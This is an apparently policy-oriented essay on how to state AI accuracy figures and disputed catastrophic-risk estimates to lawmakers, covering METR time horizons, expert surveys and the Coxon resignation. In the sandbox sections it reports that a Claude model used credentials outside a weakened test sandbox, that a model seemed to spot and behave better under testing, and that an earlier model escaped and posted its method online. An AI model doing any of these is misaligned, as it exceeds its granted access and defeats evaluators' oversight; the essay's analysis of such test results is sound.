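Better algorithms would not have prevented every harm from facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology by March 2026. Police held one of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody has published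 the number of police searches. An advocate can use Woodruff's case to argue for rules on what police must check after a match, but not to show how often the software fails.

### Twenty-seven hours, half the time

Unlike a face recognition system, which does one job, a general-purpose model does thousands, so no single accuracy figure can describe it. Researchers have looked for other measures that people outside the field can understand. The best known is the *time horizon*, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

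Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A time horizon is measured at a particular success rate, so this figure does not mean that an agency can give a model three or four days of work and expect it back finished. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omits the success rate.

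METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The horizon is the length at which predicted success is 50 percent. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that it runs unattended for 27 hours.

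When a model succeeds half the time overall, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore helps with some failures but wastes money on tasks it always fails.

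The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Office work rarely has these features. One of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026) in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen. Models have improved since, but a horizon measured on software tasks still cannot be assumed to apply to processing benefit claims. The November update included some work that depends on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

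Horizons are shorter when a job requires more reliability. According to the January note, some work is not worth automating below a 98 percent success rate, and measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 percent horizons and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the longer estimates from a different index of AI ability, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

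None of these figures is precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out early in 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should make the estimates more precise. The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. So a speaker with one minute may do better to report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

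A steady trend can hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Despite these cautions, it would also be a mistake for a policymaker to dismiss the 27-hour figure as mostly hype. Succeeding about half the time is not good enough for a payroll system, but it is enough for a hacker, who can try many targets and needs only one success. A briefing could accurately say, "The best public models succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, when a computer can check the answer."

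### A 3.1 percent escape rate, and what it is a percentage of

Evaluations of a model's behavior can also mislead because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that alarmed Congress in April. The company tested whether it would break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

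The 3.1 percent is a share of test scenarios, not of the jobs that customers give the model. Anthropic had also deliberately weakened the sandbox, so escape was easier than it should be in ordinary use. The real-world rate might therefore be much lower, but a member of Congress could easily hear the figure as "the model escapes 3 percent of the time".

The real-world rate might also be higher than the test suggests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rate may have fallen from 39 percent because the company trained the model to respect boundaries, or partly because the model has become better at recognising tests and behaves well in them. These explanations would call for different decisions about giving the model access to, say,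 a power company's network.

The weakened sandbox and the suspicion bias the estimate in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The summary of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) at least kept the words "in controlled testing". A briefing should include that qualifier and mention the suspicion too. It should not treat as meaningful the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent, which would be two escapes in a thousand scenarios.

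Another comparison from the same release can be correctly described in several ways. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A speaker could call this an improvement of 8.3 percentage points, a 10 percent relative increase or a 44 percent cut in missed flaws. None of these descriptions includes false positives, which matter to the people who have to check each reported flaw.

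Fable 5.2, the version of this model that Anthropic sells widely, has filters to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. In early tests, they blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version's filters. This could mean that they block fewer harmless requests (fewer false positives) or that they let through more of the dangerous ones (more false negatives). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. To check that, an outsider would need the share of dangerous requests that got through each version's filters.

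### The 98 percent detector

Federal law already requires companies to have evidence for some accuracy claims. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Workado of advertising its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC said independent testing found the detector 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Its developers had trained it only on academic writing, but customers used it on marketing copy, so an accuracy figure for academic writing was a poor guide to how well it would work for them.

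Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, dates the order to 28 August 2025. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also publish a description of that evidence no later than a day after making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The FTC has not yet specified what evidence is sufficient for AI, though the law firm Crowell & Moring expects such evidence to cover how a company trained and tested its model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

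The FTC's summary could have been clearer. Its press release calls 53 percent the accuracy rate and quotes an official who says that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But according to the FTC's legal analysis, the detector correctly classified about 53 percent of non-academic text *written by AI*. That figure leaves out how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing, which would matter most to a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student. If it wrongly flagged about half of human writing, the coin toss is a fair comparison. If it never flagged any, it would have been right about three quarters of the time on an even mix of human and AI text, which is far short of 98 percent but much better than a coin toss.

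### What to include with an accuracy figure

- **The task and the test material**: academic essays or marketing copy, passport portraits or street cameras.
- **Both error rates**, with what each is a percentage of: people, comparisons, scenarios or attempts.
- **The threshold or required success rate**, and whether real users will apply the same one.
- **The base rate where the system will be used**, and the number of right and wrong flags to expect there.
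- **Results for different groups of people**, as rates and not only as ratios.
- **The test conditions**, including any weakened safeguards, human help or sign that the model suspected a test.
- **The exact version, the date, the margin of error and who ran the test.**

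## How should uncertain and disputed risks be stated?

NIST can measure a face recognition algorithm's error rate by running it on millions of photos, but nobody can measure the chance that AI kills everyone, because there are no past cases to count. Policymakers still hear figures for it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A staffer explaining that figure to a senator first needs to know that it is Hubinger's judgment, not a measurement.

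### Observations, forecasts and assumptions

Briefings on AI risk often merge three kinds of claim:

- *What someone has observed.* OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Investigators can check this against computer records.
- *What someone forecasts.* Hubinger's figure is his opinion about the future. He can hold it honestly and be wrong.
- *What follows if an assumption holds.* Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it before they have better ways to align it. A senator can accept this and still doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon.

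The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to worry more about worse incidents, but nobody can use one break-in to calculate that the chance of extinction is 10 percent. A speaker who mentions both the attack and the 10 percent figure should say that the figure is a judgement.

A forecast can change severalfold depending on its assumptions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses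 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

Suppose these were the only two possibilities, and *q* is the chance of rapid progress. Then:

overall chance = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance gets an overall risk of 4 percent, and someone who gives it 75 percent gets 8 percent. They disagree only about how soon advanced AI will arrive, not about how dangerous it would be, but a policymaker who hears only "4 percent" and "8 percent" can't know that.

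### Where "10 to 25 percent" comes from

Advocates often quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes his wording, which is a chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

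In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei on stage for his "p(doom)", industry shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reported the interview, defined p(doom) more narrowly as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But things could go very badly without everyone dying, and Amodei did not say how much of the 25 percent was extinction. He was probably giving a rough impression, since his two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no room for outcomes in between.

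The range from 10 to 25 percent differs from a poll's margin of error, which statisticians calculate from the sample size. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

A guess about risk from someone who builds AI systems is still worth hearing, but listeners may mistake it for a firmer estimate. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a "10 percent" risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a 10 percent chance that their plane will crash.

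### How far experts disagree

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience of a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

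For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to be more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years unless governments and companies did more about them.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
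|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at Harvard | Much the same | None | Mean 50.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

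Much of the spread in risk estimates comes from questions that ask about harms of very different severity. A loss of $100 billion, about five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for 2025, would be terrible but far less severe than extinction.

The different questions don't fully explain the gap between the two panels' estimates. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and its experts gave this no more than a one in four chance by 2031. Saeri's panel gave almost as high a chance to a catastrophe from just one of its 24 risks, although deaths alone would count as a catastrophe only if they reached a million. Saeri's figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise, and they also count harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The two panels may also have attracted different people.

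Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026), omitted this warning and presented the experts' opinion as fact. It quoted one of the researchers saying that, unless something changes, "this is at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

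An average also hides how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A briefing can convey both by giving the middle answer, the range of answers and the exact question.

### Probability words and confidence levels

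US intelligence agencies regularly have to warn policymakers about dangers they are unsure of, and they have written rules for doing so. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements. It also gives them a fixed vocabulary, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Term | Probability |
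|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

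These words are too coarse for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" covers both a 6 percent and a 19 percent chance of catastrophe, and few policymakers would treat those alike. The scale also goes no lower than 1 percent, while LEAP's median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow.

Readers also misjudge words that express probability. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood such words in United Nations climate reports. They took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, and did better when the numerical range appeared next to the word. The participants were members of the public, but there is no obvious reason to expect busy staffers to do better, and adding the range takes only a few words.

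ODNI also distinguishes *likelihood* from *confidence*, which is how well supported a judgement is. We can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, while someone who gives human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date might have very little confidence in that estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

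Intelligence agencies have themselves struggled with confidence levels. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in about 2019 and released later, the 2007 version of the standards required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies then disagreed about the criteria, senior officials complained, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. So a speaker on AI gains little by using the label "low confidence". It is more useful to give the reason, such as "Experts disagree widely about this estimate, and nothing comparable has happened before."

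Speakers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty lowered trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments used statistics on subjects such as migration, so the result may not apply to forecasts of extinction. It is still a reason to say "between 2 and 10 percent, depending on how fast AI advances" instead of "there is considerable uncertainty".

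### Forecasts with a date

A forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong, and listeners easily forget the deadline. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all "by the end of the decade". That means by about 2030, and he gave no probability. Hubinger's 10 percent covers the next ten years, to 2036. A staffer could merge the two into a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man said.

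Nobody can score a single forecast like Hubinger's, even when it has a date. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, that will fit his forecast, because he considered it the more probable outcome. The usual test needs many forecasts, since it checks whether about a tenth of the things a forecaster calls 10 percent likely actually happen. Speakers who want policymakers to trust their long-range estimates can build a record with forecasts that can be checked sooner.

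In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked one such question, about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Within three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the predicted increase, due to a model that Anthropic had announced before the survey began.

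An older tournament run by the same institute produced a similar result. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave AI advances that later happened an average chance of 9.7 percent, while specialists gave them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These averages leave out any advances that either group wrongly expected. But if forecasters underestimate AI progress, their estimates of catastrophic risk may also be too low, since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely this century.

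Forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. His claim was clear and had a date, so anyone can now hold the mistake against him. A sceptical staffer may bring it up, and it is a fair reason to ask how he reached his estimate of extinction risk, but it is weak evidence about whether that estimate is right.

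Survey reports are sometimes corrected after publication, so anyone who quotes one in a memo should check for a later version. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a LEAP report after critics found an error in how it framed the results of one question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Rewriting a handout

In April 2026 Alon Torres published *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), a four-page handout for meetings with congressional offices. It asks Congress to prohibit superintelligence. Torres gives a source for most of his claims and labels METR's time horizons as "50% success". But a sceptical staffer could fault several claims as inaccurate, and an accurate version of each would be about as strong.

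**The chief executives' estimate.** The first page correctly attributes the 10 to 25 percent to Anthropic's chief executive. By the fourth page, "The CEOs building these systems" are saying it. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, but the handout's quotations from Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis contain no number at all. An accurate version might read:

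> Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He has said there is a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". That is his judgement, and nobody can measure the true figure. Other experts' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. But few of us would board a plane with even a 1 percent chance of crashing.

The last sentence matters because *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a companion sheet of talking points, tells advocates to answer "Experts disagree" by saying that experts put the risk between 10 and 50 percent and that "Even the floor is 10%". This is false, since the median in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, and a staffer can easily find that figure. The aeroplane comparison doesn't need a floor of 10 percent, so the advocate risks being caught making a false claim for no benefit.

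**Biological weapons.** The handout says on its first page that AI systems have "crossed bioweapons-relevant thresholds". On its second page it quotes Amodei describing models as only approaching the point where, "without safeguards", they could enable such a weapon. Both could be true of different thresholds, but the reader can't tell whose thresholds these are, or whether the tests removed the safeguards. A safer version turns the claim into a question that an office can pursue:

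> In January 2026 Amodei said that AI models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree in a field other than biology make a biological weapon. You could ask Anthropic and the government's testers at CAISI whether the newest models have reached that point and how well the safeguards work.

**The speed of progress.** According to the handout, "the rate of AI improvement appears to be doubling roughly every 4 months". What actually doubles is the time horizon. The same page says that failure rates halve only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. Both can be right if success declines only gradually as tasks get longer, but a reader who sees just the headline will expect AI to become reliable much sooner than the second figure suggests. For April 2026, Torres could have written:

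> AI can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, but it succeeds on only half of its attempts. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The length of task it can handle has been doubling about every four months.

The third page describes an earlier version of Mythos that escaped a secured test environment and then posted details of its method online "without being asked". That phrase applies only to the posting, so it leaves unclear whether the testers had asked the model to try to escape, which a careful staffer will want to know first. Yet the page's introduction says that AI systems developed all the behaviours it lists "on their own". An advocate who can't say what the testers asked the model to do should leave the example out.

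Small errors can do similar damage. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* refers to ControlAI's "140+ congressional briefings", but ControlAI gave those briefings to British parliamentarians. An advocate who repeats this to a congressional staffer will make a false claim about Congress.

### Claims that went too far

Opponents of AI regulation have overstated their case too. In late 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of working out why an AI model produces the answers it does. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim on 6 December at the Senate forum where Bourgon and Omaar also gave statements. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) told senators that recent advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem". He cited no research for this claim,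 though in the same statement he complained that people who warn of doom offer "minimal or no data".

The claim supported an argument against regulation, because officials would have less need for rules on testing a model if engineers could read its reasoning. But Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that the researcher who leads this work at Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", and that Casado later retracted it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, described what their field still could not do.

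The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the firm's letter, said that he hadn't proofread it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". The campaigners against superintelligence who report this, in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, know of no attempt by the firm or its signatories to correct the record with the US government or the British government, which had received the same claim. Casado's statement is still on Senator Schumer's website, and staffers who saved the original claim may never see a retraction posted on social media.

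These critics are careless with numbers themselves. The same page says researchers have achieved "not even one-thousandth" of the understanding that engineers had of an old chess computer, but also says that nobody calculated this. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* says that AI's creators understand "~3%" of it and gives no source. It would be accurate, and alarming enough, to say that researchers can explain only small parts of how these models work.

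People who warn about biological weapons have faced similar criticism. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus from a freely downloadable model. A version without safeguards gave some of them nearly all the key information. But the study had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the model added. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, included such a group and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the attack plans were with and without a model.

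The open-model study was reasonable evidence that a determined user could get past safeguards, but weak evidence that this made an attack more likely. Both studies tested models from 2023, which are far less capable than today's. Citing the RAND result now to show that AI does not add to the risk of an attack would be as misleading as citing the open-model study to show that it does.

Overstatements gain authority as people repeat them. In Lovely's account of the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress published false claims about what the bill required. Representative Nancy Pelosi cited them when she opposed it, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. To test the argument, someone who read only OpenAI's letter would have had to trace it back through two sets of politicians. Lovely favoured the bill,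 and not every objection to it was false.

### "Usually undermines their credibility"

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after the warnings of September 2026. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that anyone who arrives with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility", and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." That lawmaker may become a committee chair in January, when Democrats take over the chairs.

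The objection is sensible. Members can't check a forecast of extinction for themselves, and many people exaggerate to get their attention. If most of the extreme predictions they have heard turned out to be false, they will usually be right to distrust the next one. But if they reject every extreme claim, they will also reject the rare one that is true. The lawmaker seemed partly aware of this and said that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. However, the lawmaker thought it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn about it extensively when a select committee could do so.

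Toning down a risk estimate, as some advocates would, can misreport the speaker's own view. A researcher who believes the risk is over 10 percent does this by telling a senator that there are "some concerns". Axios did something similar by accident when it wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. Almost anyone could agree with that, including people who think Hubinger's estimate is absurd. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and says that policymakers should receive the message the analyst intended.

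A sincere estimate can still be wrong, however. ODNI also expects analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, so the researcher should give the senator the evidence against the estimate, including that most AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a lower figure. The researcher can choose whether to open with extinction, but honesty requires a straight answer when the senator asks how bad things could get.

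Researchers could test whether extreme estimates damage credibility. They could give randomly chosen offices the same briefing with a softened estimate, a blunt one, or a blunt one alongside other experts' figures, and later ask staff how much they trusted the speaker. For now, the evidence is the reactions of one anonymous sceptical lawmaker and dozens of alarmed ones. The alarmed lawmakers had more reason to speak publicly, so the count is weak evidence of how many colleagues privately agreed with the sceptic.

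No such experiment could settle whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. Evidence will come slowly, as it becomes clear whether AI advances as fast as the worried experts expect and whether developers can keep newer models under control. A speaker with an extreme estimate can help by giving the lawmaker a prediction for six months ahead, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete, and returning then to check it.

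## Whom do policymakers believe about AI?

A member of Congress can't check a claim that AI might kill everyone, so they have to decide how far to trust the person making it. Their trust depends mostly on how the speaker would know and what the speaker would gain if Congress believed them.

| Messenger | Reason to listen | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | They see unreleased models and internal test results | They sell the product and may want rules that suit them |
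| Company researchers | They work on the models themselves | They usually own shares, and may see only part of the company |
| Academic scientists | They have expertise and usually no product to sell | They want research funding, and may lack access to the newest models |
| Advocacy groups | They state their aims openly and follow a bill for months | They have a cause and donors to satisfy |
| Placed fellows | They bring technical skills into the office | Somebody outside the office pays them |
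| Lobbyists | They know the text of the bill and who opposes it | A client pays them |
| Constituents | They vote, and they know how AI affects their own lives | A campaign may have written their message |
| People harmed by AI products | They describe what happened to them | They may be suing, and one case doesn't reveal how common the harm is |

*Limits of Lobbying* comes closest to an experimental comparison of messengers. It found that a nonpartisan staffer influenced state legislators more than a citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. The evidence on AI in Washington is weaker, and consists mainly of what officials did after particular people had spoken.

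### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies have direct access to senior policymakers. In late September 2026, a group of them met President Trump at the White House. He then spoke to reporters alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

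Critics distrust these executives' warnings about AI as well as their reassurances. Some sceptics think companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Newsday, 2026). In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into passing rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law.

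A warning that AI could end the world can also attract investors, because a technology that powerful sounds like it is worth a great deal of money. This weakens the argument, often made in defense of AI executives, that a company looking for investors would hide its product's dangers. What the company asks for is more useful evidence. OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A staffer could ask which of those requirements OpenAI does not already meet, and what it would cost to meet them.

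*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Trump was more suspicious, and wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" after the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent legislation in mid-September.

Access to the president doesn't guarantee a friendly reception in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members harshly criticised Huang at a series of hearings in the first week of December.

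### Jacob Coxon resigns

Congress reacted more strongly to the AI researcher Jacob Coxon than it has to most chief executives. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with other things, despite a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked real websites. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

The following Tuesday Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and said a pause in AI development could be a solution. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

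Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by Wednesday evening, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with him for Axios. The Associated Press reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Views and people are different measures, because X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views.

Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger called him "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that this "could happen in the next few years".

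Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, but it is weaker as independent evidence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presents itself as more safety-minded, so Anthropic probably attracts people who were already worried about AI. Three such people who work at the same company and read the same research are likely to agree even if they are wrong.

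#### Who responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Most were Democrats, including Johnny Olszewski of Maryland, who told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency". The Republicans were more surprising. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had questioned witnesses about AI at the 2025 China hearing, wrote that "Congress cannot ignore the realities of AI" but also that "we need AI to flourish". Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, talked about AI's "catastrophic risks" on the television programme *The View*.

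The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and it included lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI policy, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

Many of them used the moment to promote proposals they already supported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. Representative Ted Lieu pointed to his existing bill with Moran for a "kill switch" that would let a person shut an AI system down. Cruz mentioned a bill that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had been working on since at least July. Coxon seems to have made these proposals more urgent without changing their content.

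Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders, who control the schedule, considered the matter pressing, and the House had only four working days left before the election.

#### Four months or three years?

News reports differed on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) had a headline about "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but Coxon told Mills he had been there for four months.

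The two figures differ because the Fortune headline attributed Coxon's time at two companies to only one. The Associated Press, which also wrote the Fortune story, reported that Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. So he had been at Anthropic for four months, after more than two and a half years at OpenAI.

In three years he could have learned how two leading developers work and what their researchers privately think, but four months gave him little time to judge Anthropic's safety practices. Staffers who repeat the Fortune version will overstate his experience at Anthropic, and opponents who mention only the four months will leave out most of his career.

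#### What he had seen

Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, though he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead.

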